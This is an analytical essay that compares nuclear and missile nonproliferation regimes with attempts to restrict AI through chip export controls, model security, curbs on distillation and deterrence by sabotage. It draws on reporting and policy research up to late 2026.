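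Enrichment plants have also become much easier to hide. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled parts, and that outsiders would find them extremely hard to detect. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp writes that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit, but that by the 1960s a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

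If Kemp is right, building a bomb has not required a vast industrial complex for decades. But a small plant still needs tonnes of uranium and a team that can run a research programme in secret for years. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions. The bottleneck now mostly delays a programme, which gives other governments time to notice it and then bargain, impose sanctions or bomb it.

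### Government ownership after 1945

The United States began by making nuclear technology a state monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private researchers might produce later. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract but had to accept frequent inspections. Laboratories and hospitals could borrow fissile material, though never enough to build a weapon.

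Congress also extended the monopoly to inventions and information. It revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or nuclear weapons, compensated the owners, and required anyone who made a new invention of this kind to report it to the commission. "Restricted data" covered all information about making atomic weapons or fissile material, even if a physicist had worked it out independently, unless the commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

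These rules kept American companies from owning the bomb, but they could not stop another government from building one. In 1949 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within months after that prediction was made. Spying had helped, and so had knowing that a bomb was possible, which the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone.

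Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, extreme secrecy protected less after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the United States wanted allies. Republicans had also long wanted private companies to own nuclear facilities. Through its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, some of which were already considering nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear power became an international business, but governments kept control of weapons.

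### The treaty and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament but set no deadline. The nuclear powers also agreed not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

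The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. In Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China initially stayed out, as did India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Any member can still leave with three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests require it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

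The controls became tougher after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Smugglers still evaded the controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, ran a smuggling network that supplied other countries.

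The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check that none is missing. They count items, take measurements and compare the results with the plant's records. The agency's glossary lists tricks they watch for, such as dummy fuel assemblies, false shipping records and material borrowed from another site for the inspection. Small amounts might also go missing over time until they add up to enough for a bomb.

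The agency judges how much missing material matters by the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
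| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from a compound such as oxide; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the state already has the necessary factories and has finished and tested the bomb's other components.

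*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA figure, because it makes different assumptions about who is building the weapon. If the IAEA switched to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. The IAEA figure is therefore partly a political compromise, and a skilled bomb-maker might need less than that amount.

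Undeclared plants are a bigger problem. In the early 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that agree to it, of which there were about 140 when Robichaud was writing. The protocol makes hiding a plant riskier, but it doesn't remove Kemp's worry about a plant the size of a cafeteria.

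### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build a bomb once it could. Three years later President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build one by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study that named eight countries that might get nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel had them by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, still have none.

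These forecasts assumed that countries would build whatever they could. By 1996 about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to make nuclear weapons in a crash programme, according to an estimate cited by the political scientist Scott Sagan. More than a dozen, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges independently. Neither Italy nor Sweden went on to build a bomb, and technical difficulty can't explain why Italy stopped, though it can explain why Libya failed.

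Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out three explanations, which he calls models:

- **Security.** States build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way.
- **Domestic politics.** Politicians, scientists or officers push for the bomb because it helps them at home.
- **Norms.** States build or reject the bomb because of what it symbolises about them, such as being modern or being a responsible member of the international community.

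The security model explains the order in which several states got the bomb. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, China to both, India to China, and Pakistan to India. The model can also explain South Africa's programme, which began as Cuban troops were arriving in Angola. By 1989 the threat from Soviet-backed forces had almost disappeared, and the government halted the programme and later destroyed the weapons.

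Other cases fit less well. India waited ten years after China's first nuclear test to conduct its own, a long time for a country responding to an urgent threat. A summary of Sagan's argument on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions Egypt and Ukraine, which had dangerous neighbours but did not seek the bomb or gave up trying. Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and traded them for economic help and security promises. Sagan concludes that each model explains some decisions well and others badly.

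A 2025 reply, *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, defends the security model. It accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that security shapes both. This is plausible for American allies such as Japan and West Germany, which had nuclear-armed neighbours and an American promise of protection. The promise made a bomb less necessary, and building one could have put the promise at risk, because protection was partly a reward for going without a bomb. Moscow used much less bargaining to keep its own allies from building nuclear weapons.

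The norm's effect is harder to test, because many of the states that accepted it had little need for a bomb anyway. Still, it probably helped neighbours trust one another. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, including Argentina and Brazil, both of which once had weapons programmes. In the two-state game, a treaty like this raises *p*, each side's estimate of how likely the other is to hold back, and inspections give each side better grounds for that estimate.

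Sagan also noted that these methods can undermine one another. An American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally reduces the ally's need for its own, but also implies that nuclear weapons are useful, which weakens the norm against having them.

Governments have used force and economic pressure on countries that alliances and norms could not persuade. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks the threat of sanctions worked better on states that were only considering a nuclear programme. This is likely but hard to prove, because those states seldom say what changed their minds.

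On this evidence, the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine more because other states chose not to have the bomb than because they lacked the technology. But that choice was easier because building a bomb was slow and expensive. If Sweden could have bought one quickly, its neighbours and allies would have had no time to offer it a better alternative.

None of this did much to limit the states that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 in January 2026, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

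### What the strikes on Iran did to inspection

Iran has tested both the physical bottleneck and the inspections. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The attackers could hit so much of the programme because it depended on a few large sites whose locations they knew.

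The strikes also ended the inspections of those sites. Just before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of it was 60 per cent uranium-235, the highest level Iran was producing, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency now cannot establish how much remains, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

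Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, or whether it held any nuclear material. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. By November they had been away from the bombed sites for 17 months, while the agency's planning assumes that a fully prepared state could turn uranium compounds into bomb parts in one to three weeks. Iran may be far from fully prepared, especially since attackers hit nuclear sites again in the 2026 war, but nobody outside the country can check.

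Bombing therefore deprived Iran of most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but it also caused outsiders to lose track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. It may also have strengthened the case for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential voices, including some world leaders, now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

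The same dispute helped cause the failure of the NPT's review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final draft included a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

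The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, because the treaty still has 191 parties and its obligations remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026). No new country has built a nuclear bomb since the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed.

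A better sign of trouble would be countries losing faith in their allies' protection. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, want French and British nuclear arrangements to supplement American ones. They are still seeking protection from allies' nuclear weapons, which is how most of them have managed without their own. The security model predicts that some would reconsider going without nuclear weapons if they stopped believing in any such protection.

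### Missiles

Governments control missiles much more loosely than nuclear weapons. The main agreement is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced in April 1987. It now has 35 members, including most of the main missile manufacturers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

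Members agree to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose these figures to describe a missile that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and in 1993 the members extended the rules to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons. Complete systems that meet both thresholds, and major parts such as their engines, belong to Category I, which members should almost always refuse to export. Members have more discretion over Category II, which includes many dual-use components.

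The thresholds exclude many weapons that armies now use. An Iranian Shahed drone flies much further than 300 km but carries only about 50 kg of explosive, so it falls outside Category I. Russia designed the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of about 280 km, just under the limit. Both weapons can destroy a power station, though neither would be a good way to deliver an early, heavy nuclear bomb.

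The MTCR is also voluntary. NTI, an American nuclear security group, describes it as an informal association without a treaty. Each government writes its own export rules and decides case by case what to sell. The regime has no inspectors, and it doesn't forbid members or anyone else to build their own missiles. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. North Korea has sold missiles or missile technology to several countries, including Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

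Space programmes make the controls harder to apply because satellite launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, stages that separate cleanly and precise guidance. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an adapted intercontinental missile, and India's first Agni missile used a stage from a satellite launcher. A country with its own launcher has solved many of the hardest problems in building a long-range missile, though it must still protect the warhead from the heat of re-entry. Under the MTCR's guidelines, members therefore restrict exports of space rockets but promise not to impede peaceful space programmes.

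The regime's best-known success is the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. They abandoned it after the regime's founders cut off technology and applied diplomatic pressure. Such controls work best on countries that need foreign parts and care about relations with the suppliers. The controls did not stop Iran, which launched more than 2,200 missiles in the 2026 war, or North Korea, which unveiled a new solid-fuel intercontinental missile in 2025.

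Some armed groups have missiles too. Yemen's Houthi movement has fired ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and ships in the Red Sea, using Iranian technology and parts. Hezbollah in Lebanon built up a large arsenal of rockets and missiles, also with Iran's help. No armed group is known to have a nuclear weapon. A state with many missiles can spare some for an armed group, but giving the group a nuclear bomb would expose the state to retaliation for whatever the group did with it.

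Conventional ballistic missiles are now spreading "at unprecedented speed", according to *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026), a short notice from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works. CNAS links the spread to the missiles' heavy use in Iran and Ukraine but gives no count of buyers or missiles, so the speed is hard to check. Russia has repeatedly fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026 according to SIPRI. Other governments have an obvious motive to acquire missiles, because they have watched them do damage that their own air forces could not.

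This usefulness in ordinary war is probably the main reason missile controls have been so much weaker than nuclear ones. A government can own nuclear weapons for decades and use them only for deterrence, which an ally's arsenal can often provide instead. Missiles are useful throughout a war, no strong taboo discourages their use, and they require nothing as scarce as fissile material. AI would be much harder to hold back than nuclear weapons. The contrast with missiles is smaller, because they have already spread to dozens of states and several militias despite nearly forty years of export controls.

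## Why AI is harder to withhold than nuclear material or missiles

A government can withhold a technology only if it controls something others need to build it. For nuclear weapons, this is enriched uranium or plutonium. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no equivalent. They call the nuclear control system "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only while buyers have no other supplier.

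Horowitz and Kahn see three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is much more general: most of its uses are commercial, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI also lacks an *excludable input*, a necessary ingredient that those who have it can keep from others. Finally, AI's value rises gradually with its performance, like that of aircraft carriers and engines. By contrast, a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude old one changes how other states treat its owner.

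A government that denies a rival only the best AI models leaves it with most of the benefit of AI. Controls that sometimes fail can still do some good, because a rival using last year's model is somewhat worse off. A single failure of nuclear controls, by contrast, may be irreversible.

Whether AI lacks an excludable input is harder to settle, because AI has several inputs and some are much easier to withhold than others.

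### Chips

Of the things needed to build AI, chips are the most like enriched uranium because a few companies dominate their supply. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced ones, and it relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules as being added "in fits and starts".

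Washington allows some sales. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets exporters apply for licences under certain conditions. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, the buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the controls. On 8 December 2026, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported the indictment of a Chinese electronics executive who had worked with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the executive owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors value the allegedly smuggled Nvidia servers at about $2.5 billion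 and say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the accused allegedly kept non-working replicas of the servers to show American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China, much as a state might show nuclear inspectors dummy fuel assemblies. The prosecutors have not yet proved any of this in court. If they are right, and each chip with its share of the server costs around $40,000, the scheme moved about 60,000 chips.

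A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but a company that rents computing time in Malaysia can send its data there and get a trained model back without moving any chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to what it calls "super intelligence" chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

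The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so a data centre can offer Chinese customers the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s before the rule applies. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a frontier model may need hundreds of thousands of chips. A customer below the threshold could therefore adapt an existing model to military work, but not train a frontier one. A Chinese customer could try to split a big job among several data centres, though the rule adds together the capacity of linked ones. Officials may find it harder to prove what an exporter knew when customers hide behind other companies.

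China also makes its own chips, but its factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is roughly enough for one frontier cluster. Huawei has since released better chips but still makes far fewer than Nvidia.

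Chinese models are not years behind American ones, despite four years of controls. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for results from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. If these percentages compare ratings, and the top rating is about 1,500, the gap is now about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Votes on chat answers are weak evidence about hacking or long engineering tasks, where the gap may be wider. Still, American officials themselves estimate their lead at only about six months.

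The controls may still have partly worked, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy all the chips they wanted. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which leaderboards don't measure. A military that wants thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws needs many chips, even if it got the model for free.

### Electricity, people and ideas

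An outsider has almost no way to withhold electricity from a large country short of bombing its power stations, which would be an act of war. A cluster of 200,000 chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, draws around 300 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Plentiful power also partly makes up for the weakness of Chinese chips, because a developer can use more of them and pay the higher electricity bill.

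Governments can refuse visas to foreign students or forbid their own specialists to work for a rival. These measures probably cause little delay for a country with universities like China's. A small state whose best engineers emigrate may be short of skilled people for decades, even if no one tries to withhold them.

Ideas spread even when governments try hard to keep them secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security like that of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

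AI companies are much less secretive than Los Alamos was. Their researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can learn which approach works from a product on sale, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. Controls on chips also give developers who are short of chips a strong reason to find methods that use fewer. Horowitz and Kahn think that better algorithms could eventually make access to the most advanced chips less of a constraint.

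### Trained models

A trained model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, but a spy or a disloyal employee needs to copy it only once. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax".

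American export law does little to restrict the spread of AI model parameters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an export category for the parameters of certain advanced models, as part of a wider rule that the Trump administration soon said it would not enforce. The November 2026 rule formally abolished the category. The United States is now tightening its controls on chips, but it has dropped this control on the models trained on them.

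Many developers publish their models. Safeguards do not help much after that, because users can cheaply remove them with further training, as Klyman and Piliero point out. They wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In 2025, Toner described a lag of months or years. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best American models.

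This delay matters only for work that needs the best model. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open models are good enough for intelligence analysis, maintenance, logistics and autonomous systems, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. An army can already download software that recognises trucks. However, the delay would grow if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

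### Model outputs

A developer that keeps its model secret still has to show customers the model's answers. Another developer can use those answers for *distillation*, which means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This takes thousands or millions of answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and the student's developer doesn't need to see the teacher's parameters.

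Elbaum considers distillation a major reason for the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. To show how cheap it can be, he cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers trained a student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. This understates the cost, because the Stanford team built its student model on Llama, so the $600 covered only the last step and came on top of the $82,000. A country that wants to distil a frontier model also needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it further.

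Chinese military researchers use the technique openly enough to publish papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including some that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had collected. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries the results:

- Researchers in Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code. They trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks, because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material.
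- The National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then help with navigation and targeting after losing its radio link.
- The Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in a simulated operation at sea.
- Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for software that monitors social media.

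Haiku was the smallest model in its family, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the researchers may have used them mainly because they were cheap and convenient. AsiaOne does not report that the drone and naval projects used American models as teachers, and developers everywhere use distillation to shrink their own models. The papers are good evidence that the Chinese military wants small models it can run itself, but weaker evidence that it depends on American ones.

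American companies can try to stop unauthorised distillation by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of questions, and hiding a model's reasoning. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the researchers used it anyway. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon breakthrough models before the public, which would delay copying for as long as the government was willing to make paying customers wait. China rejects the American accusations and says American firms do similar things. The Chinese developer Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Even if the accusations are true, it is hard to surpass a model by training only on its answers, so distillation better explains how a follower stays close than how it could take the lead.

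### Three technologies compared

Ballistic missiles fall between nuclear weapons and AI on several of these points.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ballistic missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottleneck** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Engines, guidance and protection from the heat of re-entry | Advanced chips for training frontier models; very little for using older ones |
| **Visibility** | Large plants and tests are easy to detect; a small centrifuge plant may not be | Test flights are easy to detect; mobile launchers can hide | Large data centres are easy to detect; what they are computing is not |
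| **Cost of copying** | Every bomb needs more fissile material | Every missile needs new parts and fuel | Almost nothing for the file; running it takes chips and electricity |
| **Civilian demand** | Electricity and medicine, neither of which needs a bomb | Satellite launches | Nearly every industry |
| **Owner** | Nine governments | About thirty governments and some armed groups | Mostly companies; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them |
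| **Value of an old version** | Very high | High against cities and bases, lower against modern defences | Falls in a direct contest with a newer model; stays the same for a fixed task |

The civil uses of AI are also much harder to separate from the military ones. Klyman and Piliero observe that AI has no equivalent of the distinction between reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

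The largest difference may be how easily AI can be copied. Pakistan could share a centrifuge design, but each buyer still had to build thousands of centrifuges and find the uranium. When a developer publishes an AI model, others can copy the finished product.

### The case for controlling chips

Supporters of controls have a good answer to Horowitz and Kahn, which is that parts of the chip industry are harder to copy than uranium enrichment. If Kemp is right, nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without help. But the chipmaker TSMC needs machines that only ASML makes, and the United States and its allies can tell both companies whom not to supply. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise sceptical of nuclear-style controls, also accept that governments can control computing power.

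AI chips also go out of date. A state that smuggles in 60,000 of them will need newer ones within a few years to keep up, and suppliers get another chance to refuse with each generation. By contrast, plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that gets enough for a bomb has it permanently.

Horowitz and Kahn reply that this dominance is temporary. Chinese companies have a huge incentive to build what they cannot buy, and chips slightly below the best are already spreading. Horowitz and Kahn think controls give a country "a window of time" to use well. Supporters of the controls could accept this and still want them, because a few years might matter a lot.

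Chip controls also have a political weakness. Most states that gave up the bomb got something in return, such as civilian nuclear technology or an ally's protection, but chip controls offer China nothing comparable. Hatz describes a study that compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China now similarly accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism". Under "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz also covers, participating states would regulate frontier AI and share its benefits while withholding key inputs from everyone else. This would give outsiders a reason to join, but Beijing would join only if it believed that the benefits were worth more than its own programme.

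### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most developed plan for withholding AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. The plan treats terrorists and superpowers as separate problems. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, it calls for tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protecting the parameters of models that people could badly misuse, and building in safeguards. The three do not expect these measures to stop China.

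Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence to restrain rival powers. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect others to sabotage the project, so each state would hold back. They write that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to destroying data centres or chip factories.

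The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But sabotage under MAIM is meant to prevent harm, not retaliate for it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not very encouraging, because those strikes wrecked the enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to find the uranium. After an attack on a data centre, the latest model might survive on a drive elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how they had built it.

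Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI progress for MAIM to work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because better algorithms had reduced the computing it needed. Washington could miss a breakthrough in China, or misread a stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service and attack it. Spies who watch a rival's laboratory can also steal from it, which speeds up the race they are meant to restrain.

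The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter anyone. Analysts at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses it, just as it would after an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a state and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the state still has one chance in ten of winning, so it will carry on unless a successful attack does more than about 11 in harm beyond the loss of the project. If sabotage works only half the time, that extra harm must exceed 100.

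Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could help even if the state carries on. The state would have to spend money on defences, might choose less provocative methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. They also argue that the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly true, since states already spy on each other's laboratories and have the means to attack them. But openly adopting sabotage as a policy could make states more willing to use it and give them a reason to protect their projects better.

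Better protection of AI projects would create a new danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would leave very little room for the denial and negotiation that are possible after a hack.

Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A state that could survive being second would have less reason to attack the leader. However, it is difficult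 to prepare for weapons that nobody has designed yet, and the strategy would fail if the first superintelligence could overcome all defences.

### Buying time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between supporters of strict controls and those who consider them pointless. She thinks chip controls are a realistic way to keep others from building the most advanced AI at any given time, because building it requires such large clusters of chips. People often confuse this goal with keeping others from ever reaching a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She considers chip controls hopeless for that purpose in the long run, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly.

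Suppose the computing cost of reaching a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, so that $100 million falls to about $1.2 million after four years. A rival with a tenth of the leader's original computing power would have to wait about two years for the cost to fall tenfold. If smuggling and rented chips raised its share to a third, it would wait one year. The leader would have something better by then, so the rival might never catch up, but it would have the capability that originally worried people.

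Toner imagines what would have happened to nuclear controls if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. At first governments would have watched mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective every year.

She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, governments can see what is coming and should prepare, for example by helping power companies strengthen their defences against hackers. She supports modest measures that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while.

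Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals, but much of this applies to armed forces. A military that knows a rival will have a certain hacking tool in six months can repair its systems before then, if it can work that quickly. The American military's record with cheap drones gives reason to doubt that it can. Toner accepts that the plan could fail if AI improves very quickly, since the buffers might be too short or several dangers might arrive at once.

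### Whether superintelligence would be all or nothing

Horowitz and Kahn claim that AI's value rises by degrees, but they concede that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is plausible enough for states to plan around. They expect the decisive step to be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems instead of only assisting researchers, as they do now.

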